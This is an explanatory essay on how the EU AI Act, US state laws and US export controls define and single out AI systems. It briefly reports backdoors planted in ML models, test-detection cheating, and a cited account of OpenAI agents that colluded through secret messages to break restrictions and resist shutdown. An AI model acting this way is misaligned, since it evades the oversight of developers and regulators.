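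A dishonest developer can make the problem much worse. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a hidden flaw in any machine learning model. Someone who can only query the original and altered models can't feasibly find an input on which they differ, but the developer can use a secret key to produce such inputs at will.

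Testing every input avoids the need for statistics but soon becomes impractical. A program with two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs. Checking them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. Ten thousand computers could finish in three weeks, but a third 32-bit input would make the job 4.3 billion times longer. A proof can cover all these inputs at once. The few lines of algebra that showed the lender's network to be correct work for every non-negative x.

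### When nobody can recover the original form

Suppose a law covers neural networks, and the lender submits the 16-row table. The if-then rule and the network produce the same table, so no one can tell from the table which one it came from.

Most programs are too large to turn into a table, but cryptographers have found a way to get a similar effect. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites programs without changing their function, so that if two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient method can tell their rewritten versions apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Boaz Barak and colleagues proposed the idea in 2001. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build one from assumptions that cryptographers considered well founded, though their construction is far too slow for practical use.

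With a practical version, the lender could pad the if-then rule to the size of the network and obfuscate either one. An inspector with only the resulting file could not feasibly work out whether it began as a neural network. Ordinary obfuscation, such as renaming variables and scrambling the order of steps, doesn't guarantee this, but it can already make a program's original form hard to recover.

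Obfuscation hides a program's form but doesn't change its outputs, so an inspector can learn as much from running the obfuscated version as from running the original. She could also ask the lender for the original source code and development records, or refuse to approve a program that nobody can read.

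## How the EU AI Act separates AI systems from other software

The European Union's AI Act covers "AI systems", and whether a program counts as one depends partly on how people built it. The program file doesn't always show this, so an inspector may need the program's development records to find out whether the Act applies.

### From a list of techniques to "inference"

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act defined an AI system as software that was developed with at least one technique listed in an annex and could generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The annex listed machine learning, including deep learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists; and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". The last entry would have covered a great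 deal of ordinary software, since a line of best fit in a spreadsheet is a statistical approach and a route planner uses search.

The EU's national governments dropped the last entry from their version in 2022. The European Parliament dropped the whole list in 2023 and started instead from a definition that named no techniques, written by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD revised its definition that November, during negotiations on the Act, and the Act follows the revised definition almost word for word. The main difference is that the OECD mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, while the Act makes them part of the definition.

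Article 3(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines an AI system as a "machine-based system that is designed to operate ..." and that may adapt after deployment. The system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" to meet stated or unstated objectives. Those outputs, such as predictions, recommendations, decisions or new content, must be able to affect a physical or virtual environment. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this definition into seven elements.

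Six of the definition's seven elements exclude very little. Villalobos-Quesada points out in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* (2026) that spell checkers and tax calculators also run on machines, have objectives and produce outputs that can influence something. Adaptiveness is optional, because the system only "may" have it. The Commission counts a system as autonomous enough if it turns typed inputs into an output without a person controlling the output or specifying it exactly. The lender's table might fail this test if a person typed in every answer, but nearly all other software would pass.

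The remaining term in the Act's definition of an AI system is "infers", which recital 12 explains. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, which courts use to interpret it but which are not binding by themselves. Under recital 12, inference covers both obtaining outputs and deriving "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". Every program obtains outputs from inputs, so only the second meaning can separate AI from other software. That meaning mostly concerns how people build a system.

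The recital then lists two kinds of technique that make inference possible: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. These are the first two entries of the 2021 annex, so part of that list survives in a less prominent place. The recital also contains the Act's best-known exclusion, under which the definition should not cover systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

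### What each exclusion depends on

The Commission first published its guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them on July 29. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines exclude several kinds of software, for reasons that have little in common:

| Excluded software | Paragraphs | Example | What the exclusion depends on |
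|---|---|---|---|
| Basic data processing | 46 | A database filter that finds last month's customers | Origin: no learning at any stage |
| Descriptive statistics | 47 | A dashboard of sales by region | Function: it presents data but recommends nothing |
| Aids to mathematical optimisation | 42–45 | A trained model that speeds up a weather simulation | Form, purpose and length of use |
| Classical heuristics | 48 | A chess program that looks ahead | Form and origin: fixed rules, no learning from data |
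| Simple prediction | 49–51 | A forecast that always gives the average past price | Function: a basic statistical rule would do as well |

A developer can't easily qualify for the exclusion for basic data processing by rewriting a program. The exclusion applies only if no "learning, reasoning or modelling" took place "at any stage of the system lifecycle". If the lender trains a network and then copies its answers into a table, the lifecycle still includes the training, though only accurate records would show it.

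However, the European Commission is inconsistent about whether a system's origin matters. Near the end of the guidelines, it writes that the decision should be based on a system's "specific architecture and functionality". By that test, the lender's network would be classified the same way whether a programmer chose its six weights or training produced them.

The exclusion for optimisation also conflicts with a test based purely on origin. It covers models that estimate cloud physics for a weather forecast or allocate a satellite's bandwidth, although both learn from data. The Commission reasons that such models only speed up a calculation and do not adjust a "decision making" model. In effect, it treats the weather model like the conventional software it approximates. By the same logic, a network trained to reproduce the lender's hand-written rule could also fall outside the Act, but the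 Commission doesn't extend its reasoning to that case.

According to paragraph 42, long use can be a sign that a system does basic data processing, if it has been used "in consolidated manner for many years". If that were enough on its own, a program could stop being AI just because people had used it for long enough. The Commission calls long use only an indication, and it can hardly be more than that, since banks have used neural networks to read handwritten cheques since the 1990s.

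The exclusion for simple prediction depends entirely on results, so a network with a billion weights would fall outside the Act if it predicted no better than an average. This test would treat equivalent programs alike, but it could also group together programs that behave differently. "Performance" presumably means accuracy, and equally accurate models can make different decisions about the same person. Villalobos-Quesada notes that the Commission sets no threshold. In credit scoring, simple statistical models often come close to the accuracy of complex ones, so a generous reading could exempt many neural networks that banks use. That reading is probably wrong, because the Commission's own examples are much simpler, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

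### Expert systems and the chess program

The chess program in paragraph 48 uses a method called minimax. It looks several moves ahead and scores the positions it could reach, for instance by counting 1 point for a pawn and 9 for a queen. It then chooses its move assuming the opponent will always make the most damaging reply. Suppose the replies to move A lead to scores of +3 or −5, and the replies to move B lead to +1 or 0. The program values A at −5 and B at 0, so it plays B.

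This is a textbook search method. Yet in paragraph 39, the European Commission includes "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches that make software AI. Recital 12 doesn't mention search; the phrase comes from the last entry of the 2021 annex, which lawmakers removed, and the Commission has put it back under a different heading.

The Commission excludes the chess program because it can assess positions "without requiring prior learning from data". But the expert systems that paragraph 39 counts as AI don't learn from data either. They work from knowledge that specialists have written down, and one of the Commission's prominent examples is early software for medical diagnosis. In paragraph 55, the Commission refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems", so it counts some medical expert systems as AI and others as non-AI.

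Like an expert system, a minimax program reaches conclusions that nobody wrote out, and its piece values are a form of expert knowledge. This weakens one possible defence of the guidelines, that an expert system combines facts in ways its programmers never wrote out while a heuristic follows a fixed procedure. The Commission's more general reason, that excluded systems have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output, is also weak, because Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied mainly on minimax search.

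The paragraph on chess is the easier of the two to doubt. Lawmakers clearly expected developers to build some AI systems without training them. Article 10(6), which the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) restates, has a special data rule for high-risk AI systems "not using techniques involving the training of AI models". That rule would apply to few systems if the definition excluded every untrained system.

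Employers can use the same methods as chess programs. Suppose a delivery company writes a program that searches for the best way to share out shifts and gives riders points for past punctuality. Allocating tasks based on workers' individual behaviour is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so the company could face heavy duties if paragraph 39 applies and none if paragraph 48 does. If the company instead set the points by fitting them to past data and got exactly the same numbers, the program would be identical, but the case for calling it AI would be much stronger.

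### One scoring function in four versions

The lender's program, which outputs the larger of two scores from 0 to 3, can illustrate the Act's distinction between AI systems and other software. A programmer could write the if-then rule by hand, or a training procedure could use past cases to find the weights of the two-unit network.

A training procedure could also learn a decision tree, which other software could export as code. Learned trees usually compare one score at a time with a fixed number, so the exported code might output 3 if either score is 3, otherwise 2 if either is 2, otherwise 1 if either is 1, and otherwise 0.

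Finally, an employee could retype the exported tree. If she notices that it always returns the larger score, she might type the original if-then rule instead.

All four versions give every applicant the same answer. A function this simple might qualify as simple prediction, but that exclusion would apply to all four alike, so the verdicts below assume that the example stands for a more realistic scoring system:

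| Version | Where the rules came from | Is it an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | A programmer | No |
| Trained network | Training | Yes |
| Exported tree | Training | Almost certainly |
| Retyped tree | Training, then a person | Unclear |

The hand-written rule is the clearest case for exclusion under both recital 12 and paragraph 46. The case for exclusion becomes less clear as the number of rules grows. If the lender collects 2,000 rules from its loan officers and uses software that chains them together, the program looks much more like an expert system. The Commission doesn't explain where ordinary programming ends and an expert system begins.

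The trained network is AI because it learned from data. Fixing its weights before deployment makes no difference, since adaptiveness is optional.

The exported tree contains only if-then rules, but they are not "defined solely by natural persons" because a training procedure defined them. The Act therefore has no general exemption for rule-based code. A developer who unwraps a trained ReLU network into if-else tests still has a program whose numbers came from training. The Commission's view is that an element of the definition can be present in only one phase of a system's life. This is hard to reconcile with an argument Villalobos-Quesada considers for the opposite result, that what a system does after deployment might deserve more weight because the Act regulates products that companies put on the market.

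For the retyped tree, the answer depends on what "defined" means. The employee defined all the rules if writing a rule into the program is enough to define it. But if defining a rule means deciding its content, she only copied rules that the training procedure had produced. The word "solely" supports the second reading, as does the Commission's reference to "any stage of the system lifecycle". The lender could still reply that the employee's program is a new system, whose lifecycle began when she started typing.

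Both answers have awkward consequences. If retyping is enough, a lender can quickly take a small model out of the Act without changing any of its decisions. If it is never enough, the Act covers many ordinary rules of thumb. For example, doctors use paper scorecards whose points come from statistical studies of patients. A programmer who turned one into an app would be using rules that a computer had fitted to data, even if she had never seen the data or the model.

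A court could reasonably look at how much the employee decided for herself. If she copied every number without asking why it was there, it would make sense to treat the tree as learned. If she checked each rule against the lender's experience, changed some and could defend the rest, the rules would be much closer to her own. But under this test, identical files could be classified differently, because the employee who simplifies the tree ends up with the same text as the programmer who never used training.

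When a language model writes a payroll program, no natural person has defined all the rules, so the recital's exclusion may not cover it. That can't be enough to make the program an AI system, or Bun would have become one when a model translated it into Rust. The better view is that software outside the exclusion must still meet the definition in Article 3(1) to count as an AI system. A payroll program that only applies fixed tax rates doesn't meet it, because it doesn't infer anything in the relevant sense.

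### The dispute over logistic regression

Lenders care most about logistic regression, a much older technique that turns several facts about a person into a probability. It multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant and puts the total, z, through the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For example, suppose a model estimates the chance of repayment with z = −3 + x + 0.5y. An applicant with x = 3 and y = 2 has z = 1 and a 73% chance of repaying. A computer finds the constant and the coefficients by fitting them to data on past loans.

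A logistic regression model is mathematically identical to a neural network with a single sigmoid unit. The two can have the same weights, training procedure and outputs. Anyone who calls one AI and the other traditional statistics must rely on their names or histories.

Banks campaigned for that distinction before the Act became law. The European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) cites the European Central Bank's view that credit models are not risky if they use only simple techniques, such as regression or decision trees, under human supervision. In the federation's *Joint Statement*, industry groups also asked lawmakers to amend the recital to separate AI from traditional techniques used in isolation. Recital 12 as adopted refers to "simpler traditional software systems" but doesn't mention regression.

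*Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on February 5, 2025, that the Commission had delayed its guidelines on the definition of an AI system because its departments disagreed about logistic regression in credit scoring. The guidelines came out the next day, and *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they excluded systems based on logistic regression. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, says it helped move the Commission towards a narrower interpretation, but admits that the status of long-established statistical models is still open.

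Whether logistic regression itself is exempt is unclear because of how the Commission worded paragraph 42. The paragraph excludes systems that accelerate or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Taken literally, this exempts software that speeds up logistic regression, not logistic regression itself. Villalobos-Quesada thinks this is probably what the Commission meant. The sentence is muddled on any reading, because logistic regression is a model that people fit to data using an optimisation method, not an optimisation method itself.

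The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, reads the paragraph in the same way. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) relies on paragraph 45, where the Commission contrasts improving a system's computational performance with adjusting its decision-making model. In ICCL's view, the Act covers using regression to decide who gets a public benefit, because this involves a decision-making model.

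The banks' reading has some support too. The Commission says that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and that long use can be a sign of this. This description fits logistic regression much better than it fits new machine-learning tools for satellites. Given the reported dispute inside the Commission, the paragraph looks like a compromise between the two camps. The law firm Reed Smith's summary, *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, repeats the ambiguity by putting regression in brackets after "traditional optimization methods".

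ICCL's stronger objection is that the Commission's reasoning contradicts recital 12, and that a non-binding guideline can't override the Act. Under the recital, a system that can infer goes beyond basic data processing because inference enables "learning, reasoning or modelling". The Commission accepts that the excluded models can infer, yet still classes them as basic data processing. ICCL also calls it bizarre to consider how long people have used a system. The Commission kept the sentences ICCL had criticised when it formally adopted the guidelines in July.

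Leaseurope defends the exclusion by arguing that logistic regression is deterministic, interpretable and fixed after deployment. A trained network with fixed weights can also be deterministic, and a system can count as AI under the Act without changing after deployment. Interpretability is a better argument, because a loan officer can see what each coefficient does. That is a good reason to impose lighter duties, but interpretability isn't part of the definition in Article 3(1).

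Villalobos-Quesada tested the definition on SPIDeRR, a logistic regression system that uses an online questionnaire to estimate the probability that someone has one of several rheumatic diseases. Researchers chose the questions the model uses, and a computer fitted the coefficients to data from earlier respondents. The system is not yet in use. Its coefficients will stay fixed once it is deployed, and a person could in principle do the calculation by hand.

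SPIDeRR clearly has four of the seven elements and lacks adaptiveness, which is optional. Villalobos-Quesada finds autonomy and inference during development, but little or none during use. She reaches no firm conclusion because neither the Act nor the Commission explains how to weigh the two phases.

The guidelines arguably support a firmer answer. The Commission writes that "infers" refers to the building phase, when SPIDeRR learned from data. It also counts a system as autonomous if it takes manual inputs but produces an output by itself, as SPIDeRR does. Unless one of the disputed exclusions applies, SPIDeRR is probably an AI system, and so is a bank's logistic regression model. A bank that relies on paragraph 42 to stay outside the Act runs a real risk that the Act applies to its model anyway.

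If a court exempted logistic regression by name, a lender could exploit the exemption by distilling a neural network into a logistic regression model, at least for a simple scoring task.

Lawyers who advise companies have mostly complained about the uncertainty. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds no obvious logic behind the examples and argues that the guidelines magnify the recital's contradictions about human-defined rules. Matheson's *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an "AI system"* says the guidelines don't give businesses the legal certainty they had hoped for. Villalobos-Quesada reports that uncertainty already leads researchers to treat simple statistical tools as AI to be safe.

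### How much depends on being an AI system

The Commission has a good general answer to these complaints. The Act attaches most of its duties to particular uses, so the "vast majority" of AI systems "will not be subject to any regulatory requirements". If a shop uses logistic regression to forecast umbrella sales, it hardly matters whether the forecast counts as AI. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules, some of which depend on training compute.

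That answer is not quite right even for the umbrella forecast, because Article 4 applies to every AI system. It requires everyone who provides or professionally uses one to support their staff's understanding of AI. The European Parliament and Council softened this duty in 2026, so companies don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

The answer fails for credit scoring, where the dispute began. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) confirm that an AI system is high-risk if its provider intends it to assess people's creditworthiness for loans or mortgages. The narrow exceptions include systems that mainly detect fraud, systems used only to set prices, and systems used only for non-essential credit, such as holiday loans. All four versions of the lender's program have the same high-risk use, so whether the duties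 apply to each version depends only on whether it meets the definition of an AI system. Two applicants with the same scores and the same result could have different protection under the Act, depending on whether their lender trained its program or wrote it.

The Act's bans also cover only AI systems. It prohibits certain kinds of social scoring, in which an organisation rates people's behaviour and treats them badly as a result. An organisation that did this with hand-written rules would seem to escape the ban, even if using a trained system to produce identical ratings would violate it. Other laws may cover some of these cases. EU data protection law, for example, restricts fully automated decisions about people whatever technique the software uses.

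### Changes in 2026

Lawmakers left Article 3(1) unchanged when they amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus in 2026, though they could have used the amendments to settle the matter. The amendments change the definition of a "safety component" and add definitions of smaller companies. Lawmakers adopted the Omnibus on July 8, and it took effect on July 27, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

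According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as credit and hiring from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Until then, lenders have less reason to ask a court whether their regression models are AI.

The May draft doesn't resolve the question either. It repeats Article 3(1), refers readers to the 2025 guidelines for an explanation, and cites no court judgment on the definition. Its part on credit scoring doesn't mention logistic regression. In June, DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reported that financial companies still struggle to tell which of their systems are AI and where one system ends and another begins.

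Under the draft, high-risk systems that financial institutions put into service before the rules start to apply don't have to comply unless their design later changes significantly. Suppose that in 2028 a lender replaces an exempt network with an exactly equivalent decision tree so that its staff can read the program's rules. Every applicant would still get the same result, but the system's design would arguably have changed, so the lender could lose its exemption.

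## Rules tied to training compute, model weights or capability

The models behind today's chatbots are clearly AI, so the dispute over "infers" matters little to the companies that build them. Lawmakers who worry about the most powerful models need another way to single them out, and have tried using the amount of computation in training, the resulting weights, and the abilities of the finished system.

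### What counts as training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A common estimate for a language model is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. For a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above all of these thresholds:

| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it means |
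|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ | Probably a general-purpose AI model, if it can generate language or turn text into images or video |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10²⁵ | A presumption of "high-impact capabilities", with duties to assess and reduce systemic risks |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | A "frontier model", if it is also a foundation model |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | 10²⁶ | The same as in California |

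The lowest figure, 10²³ operations, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) and is only an indicator that a model is general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10²⁴ operations, and a versatile model can qualify with fewer than 10²³. Both states define a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

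California's law counts "integer or floating-point operations", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), while the EU Act mentions only floating-point operations, the kind of arithmetic computers use for fractions. A developer who trained entirely in whole numbers could therefore claim to have used none under the EU Act. The Commission tells providers to count all operations equally whatever their precision, which suggests it would reject the claim.

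Lawmakers also have to decide which arithmetic belongs to which model. For the EU's systemic-risk threshold, the Commission's general rule is to include all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it makes several exceptions. These are the results for some common changes to an existing model:

| Change | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering units, or writing the weights into program code | Original training still counts | Original training still counts |
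| Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Adds to the total | Adds to the total |
| Merging two models' weights | Training of both counts | Not spelled out |
| Distilling it into a new student | Teacher's training doesn't count, but generating non-public training text does | No rule on teachers |

An exact rewrite doesn't help a developer stay under a compute threshold, because the compute that produced the weights still counts, but distillation can help a lot. Suppose the trillion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of text, and another developer uses them to train a student with 50 billion parameters. Training the student takes 3 × 10²³ operations. Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10²⁴ in total. The Commission counts those operations too, unless the text is publicly accessible. The student's total is then 2.3 × 10²⁴, less than a quarter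 of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If the teacher's training also counted, the total would be above 1.2 × 10²⁶.

The answer may be different for a company that distils its own model. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends. On that reading, a small student could carry its teacher's systemic-risk duties if the teacher's provider trained it, but not if an outsider trained an identical one. But the Commission excludes the teacher's training compute "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the guidelines support either answer.

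Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵. The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently this large. Its underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A little training can do that, for instance by stopping a model from refusing dangerous requests, but the rule of thumb would miss it.

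New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, also covered smaller models "with similar capabilities" that developers distilled from a frontier model, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The clause would have covered the student in the example, but only if its developer had spent over $5 million on a single frontier model and over $100 million in total. Legislators removed the clause in March 2026, in amendments that mostly brought the law into line with California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. A court could hardly read the removed clause back into the law. Like any rule on distillation, it would also have been hard to enforce by examining only the finished model.

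The amended law may have another gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and a second fine-tunes it with 2 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the result is a frontier model. But the text published by the New York State Senate defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold, and neither company fits a literal reading of that definition. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers them. This is prudent because a court might attribute the whole total to the company that did the fine-tuning.

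### Whether compute is still a good proxy

Lawmakers use training compute, a fact about a model's origin, as a proxy for what the model can do. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, argue that it may quickly become a poor guide to risk as distillation, fine-tuning and specialised smaller models advance. They want the EU's AI Office to reconsider the thresholds. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, though the paper attributes its views only to the three researchers. California's legislature conceded part of this point in *California SB 53* (2025), finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

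Other critics think the EU's threshold covers too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass 10²⁵ within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating the 2023 figure, though a review was among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Both complaints can be right. Raising the threshold would release models that are no longer exceptional, but it would also let more capable student models through.

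The EU can correct for some of this case by case. The Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A provider above the threshold may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it can't rely on the model's safeguards to make that case. California and New York define a frontier model by its training compute, so a model below 10²⁶ operations falls outside their laws however capable it is.

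The best argument for compute is that a developer knows it early, before there is a model whose abilities can be tested. Developers have to plan and reserve chips before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start. They must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. Compute also combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number, which the developer can work out from its own records. The Commission accepts a margin of error of 30%, so a reported 9 × 10²⁴ could really be 1.17 × 10²⁵. So rough a number is tolerable if the threshold only decides which models a regulator examines more closely, but it is a weak basis for deciding which models are dangerous.

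Regulators depend on those records because the weight file alone doesn't show how much compute went into training. The Commission has been able to enforce its rules with fines since August 2, 2026. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Controls on weights

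The US government tried to control weights directly in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Published weights were exempt, since anyone could already download them.

A control of this kind handles exact rewrites fairly well. It describes the weights instead of listing their hashes, so an exporter couldn't avoid the control by reordering the network's units. But a foreign developer with access to the model's answers could use them to train a student model abroad without importing any weights.

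The rule had little chance to work before the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the outcome as a policy of not enforcing the rule, while Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on its blog, calls the rule rescinded. Either way, the government had no general control on model weights in effect a year later, when it decided that two models were too dangerous for foreigners to use.

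### The June 2026 letters

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. This included its own foreign employees in the United States. According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, a US company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

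Anthropic replied that it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government. A second letter on June 26 allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but didn't mention exemptions for Fable 5. On June 30, Anthropic announced in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models and that Anthropic would begin restoring access the next day.

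The law firm Mayer Brown writes that, before this letter, Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce also treated remote access as a "release" of the model, although a customer who sends a prompt and reads the answer receives no weights, source code or description of the architecture.

That is the main objection to the letter. Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But in a 2016 rule, the department's export bureau said that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had also told companies that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is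 transferred. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

The two legal provisions cited in the letter raised further problems. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, yet the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis to worry about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence worldwide. The regulations also define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, which the letter didn't identify.

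According to the Harvard essay, Commerce would likely reply that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to release. But the regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from the rule about foreign nationals in the United States, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The essay argues that, by the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a model's answer a release.

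Source code and object code are two implementations of the same function. The regulations distinguish between them because source code shows an engineer how the program works and object code mostly doesn't. These rules protect knowledge of how to make something, which is intensional because it depends on the implementation. The Commerce Department was worried about what the models could do for anyone who used them, and a rule about releasing technology is poorly suited to that concern.

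Distillation also requires many answers from the model, as the scale of the campaigns Anthropic reported suggests. A limit on the number of queries would address copying more directly than a ban on all foreign users. But it would not stop a single user from asking for working attack code.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that individual answers may be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item. This would avoid the problem of access, because the user receives the answer. It would also tie the control to function, so two models that gave the same dangerous answer would be treated the same whatever their weights. But the letter targeted two named models rather than their answers. A control on a named model is easy to apply to its maker, but it would not cover a distilled copy with a different name.

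Lifting the controls ended the disruption but did not settle whether Commerce had the power to impose them. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish technical criteria for the models that concern it, so that other developers could tell whether their own models meet them.

### Banning a capability

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban AI systems based on what they can do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on September 3, 2026, and published a summary but not the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The summary says the ban would cover systems that match or exceed human performance across a "broad range" of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It would also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the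 US government. People who break or evade the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

Critics say this definition covers AI that people already use. The magazine Reason made this argument in the title of a November 2026 article, *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* The summary's wording gives the argument some support, because it doesn't specify how many tasks make a "broad range" or whether the human in the comparison is an average person or an expert. Current models already outperform most people on many exams, programming tasks and mathematical problems. If "human" means the best expert in each field and "broad" means nearly every field, the definition covers much less.

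*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. It also extends the ban to systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". Under the summary, however, a new federal agency would help remove such abilities, along with unauthorised cyberattacks. A developer whose existing model had one of them would be breaking the law under the announcement's version, but might only have to repair the model under the summary's.

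Sanders and Casar may not regard this reach as a mistake, since their bill would also pause advanced AI development until the new agency had rules in place. They argue that companies are losing control of systems that their own leaders admit they don't fully understand. They point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if the technology outpaced their safeguards, and argue that none has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. Someone who accepts that account would think a definition that excludes every existing system comes too late. According to the Reason article, by November Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

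An exact rewrite can't change which capabilities a system exhibits, so the first half of the definition treats equivalent programs alike. One successful test establishes that a system has a capability, but even a hundred failures don't rule it out, because the testers may have used the wrong prompts.

Without the words "can easily be modified", a company could train a banned system, add a single instruction that makes it fail the government's tests, and leave customers to delete the instruction. But the phrase makes the ban depend partly on form, since equivalent models can differ in how easy they are to retrain. And almost any capable model becomes more capable when a programmer connects it to a search engine or lets it run code. The summary doesn't specify who must find the change easy, or how much work still counts as easy. A limit on cost or compute, like the Commission's one-third rule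 but much lower, would at least give testers something to measure. Courts would probably insist on that kind of precision because violators could face prison.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

The rules in the EU and the two states set compute thresholds for models, and the Commerce letters restricted models, but Sanders and Casar would ban systems. A model usually reaches the public inside a product that also has instructions, filters and tools, and drafters seldom define the boundary between model and system. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of an AI system or related terms in their review but only 43 of an AI model, many of which merely describe the model as part of a system. For neural networks, they propose defining the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and the system as the model plus everything else, including the interface that handles inputs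 and outputs.

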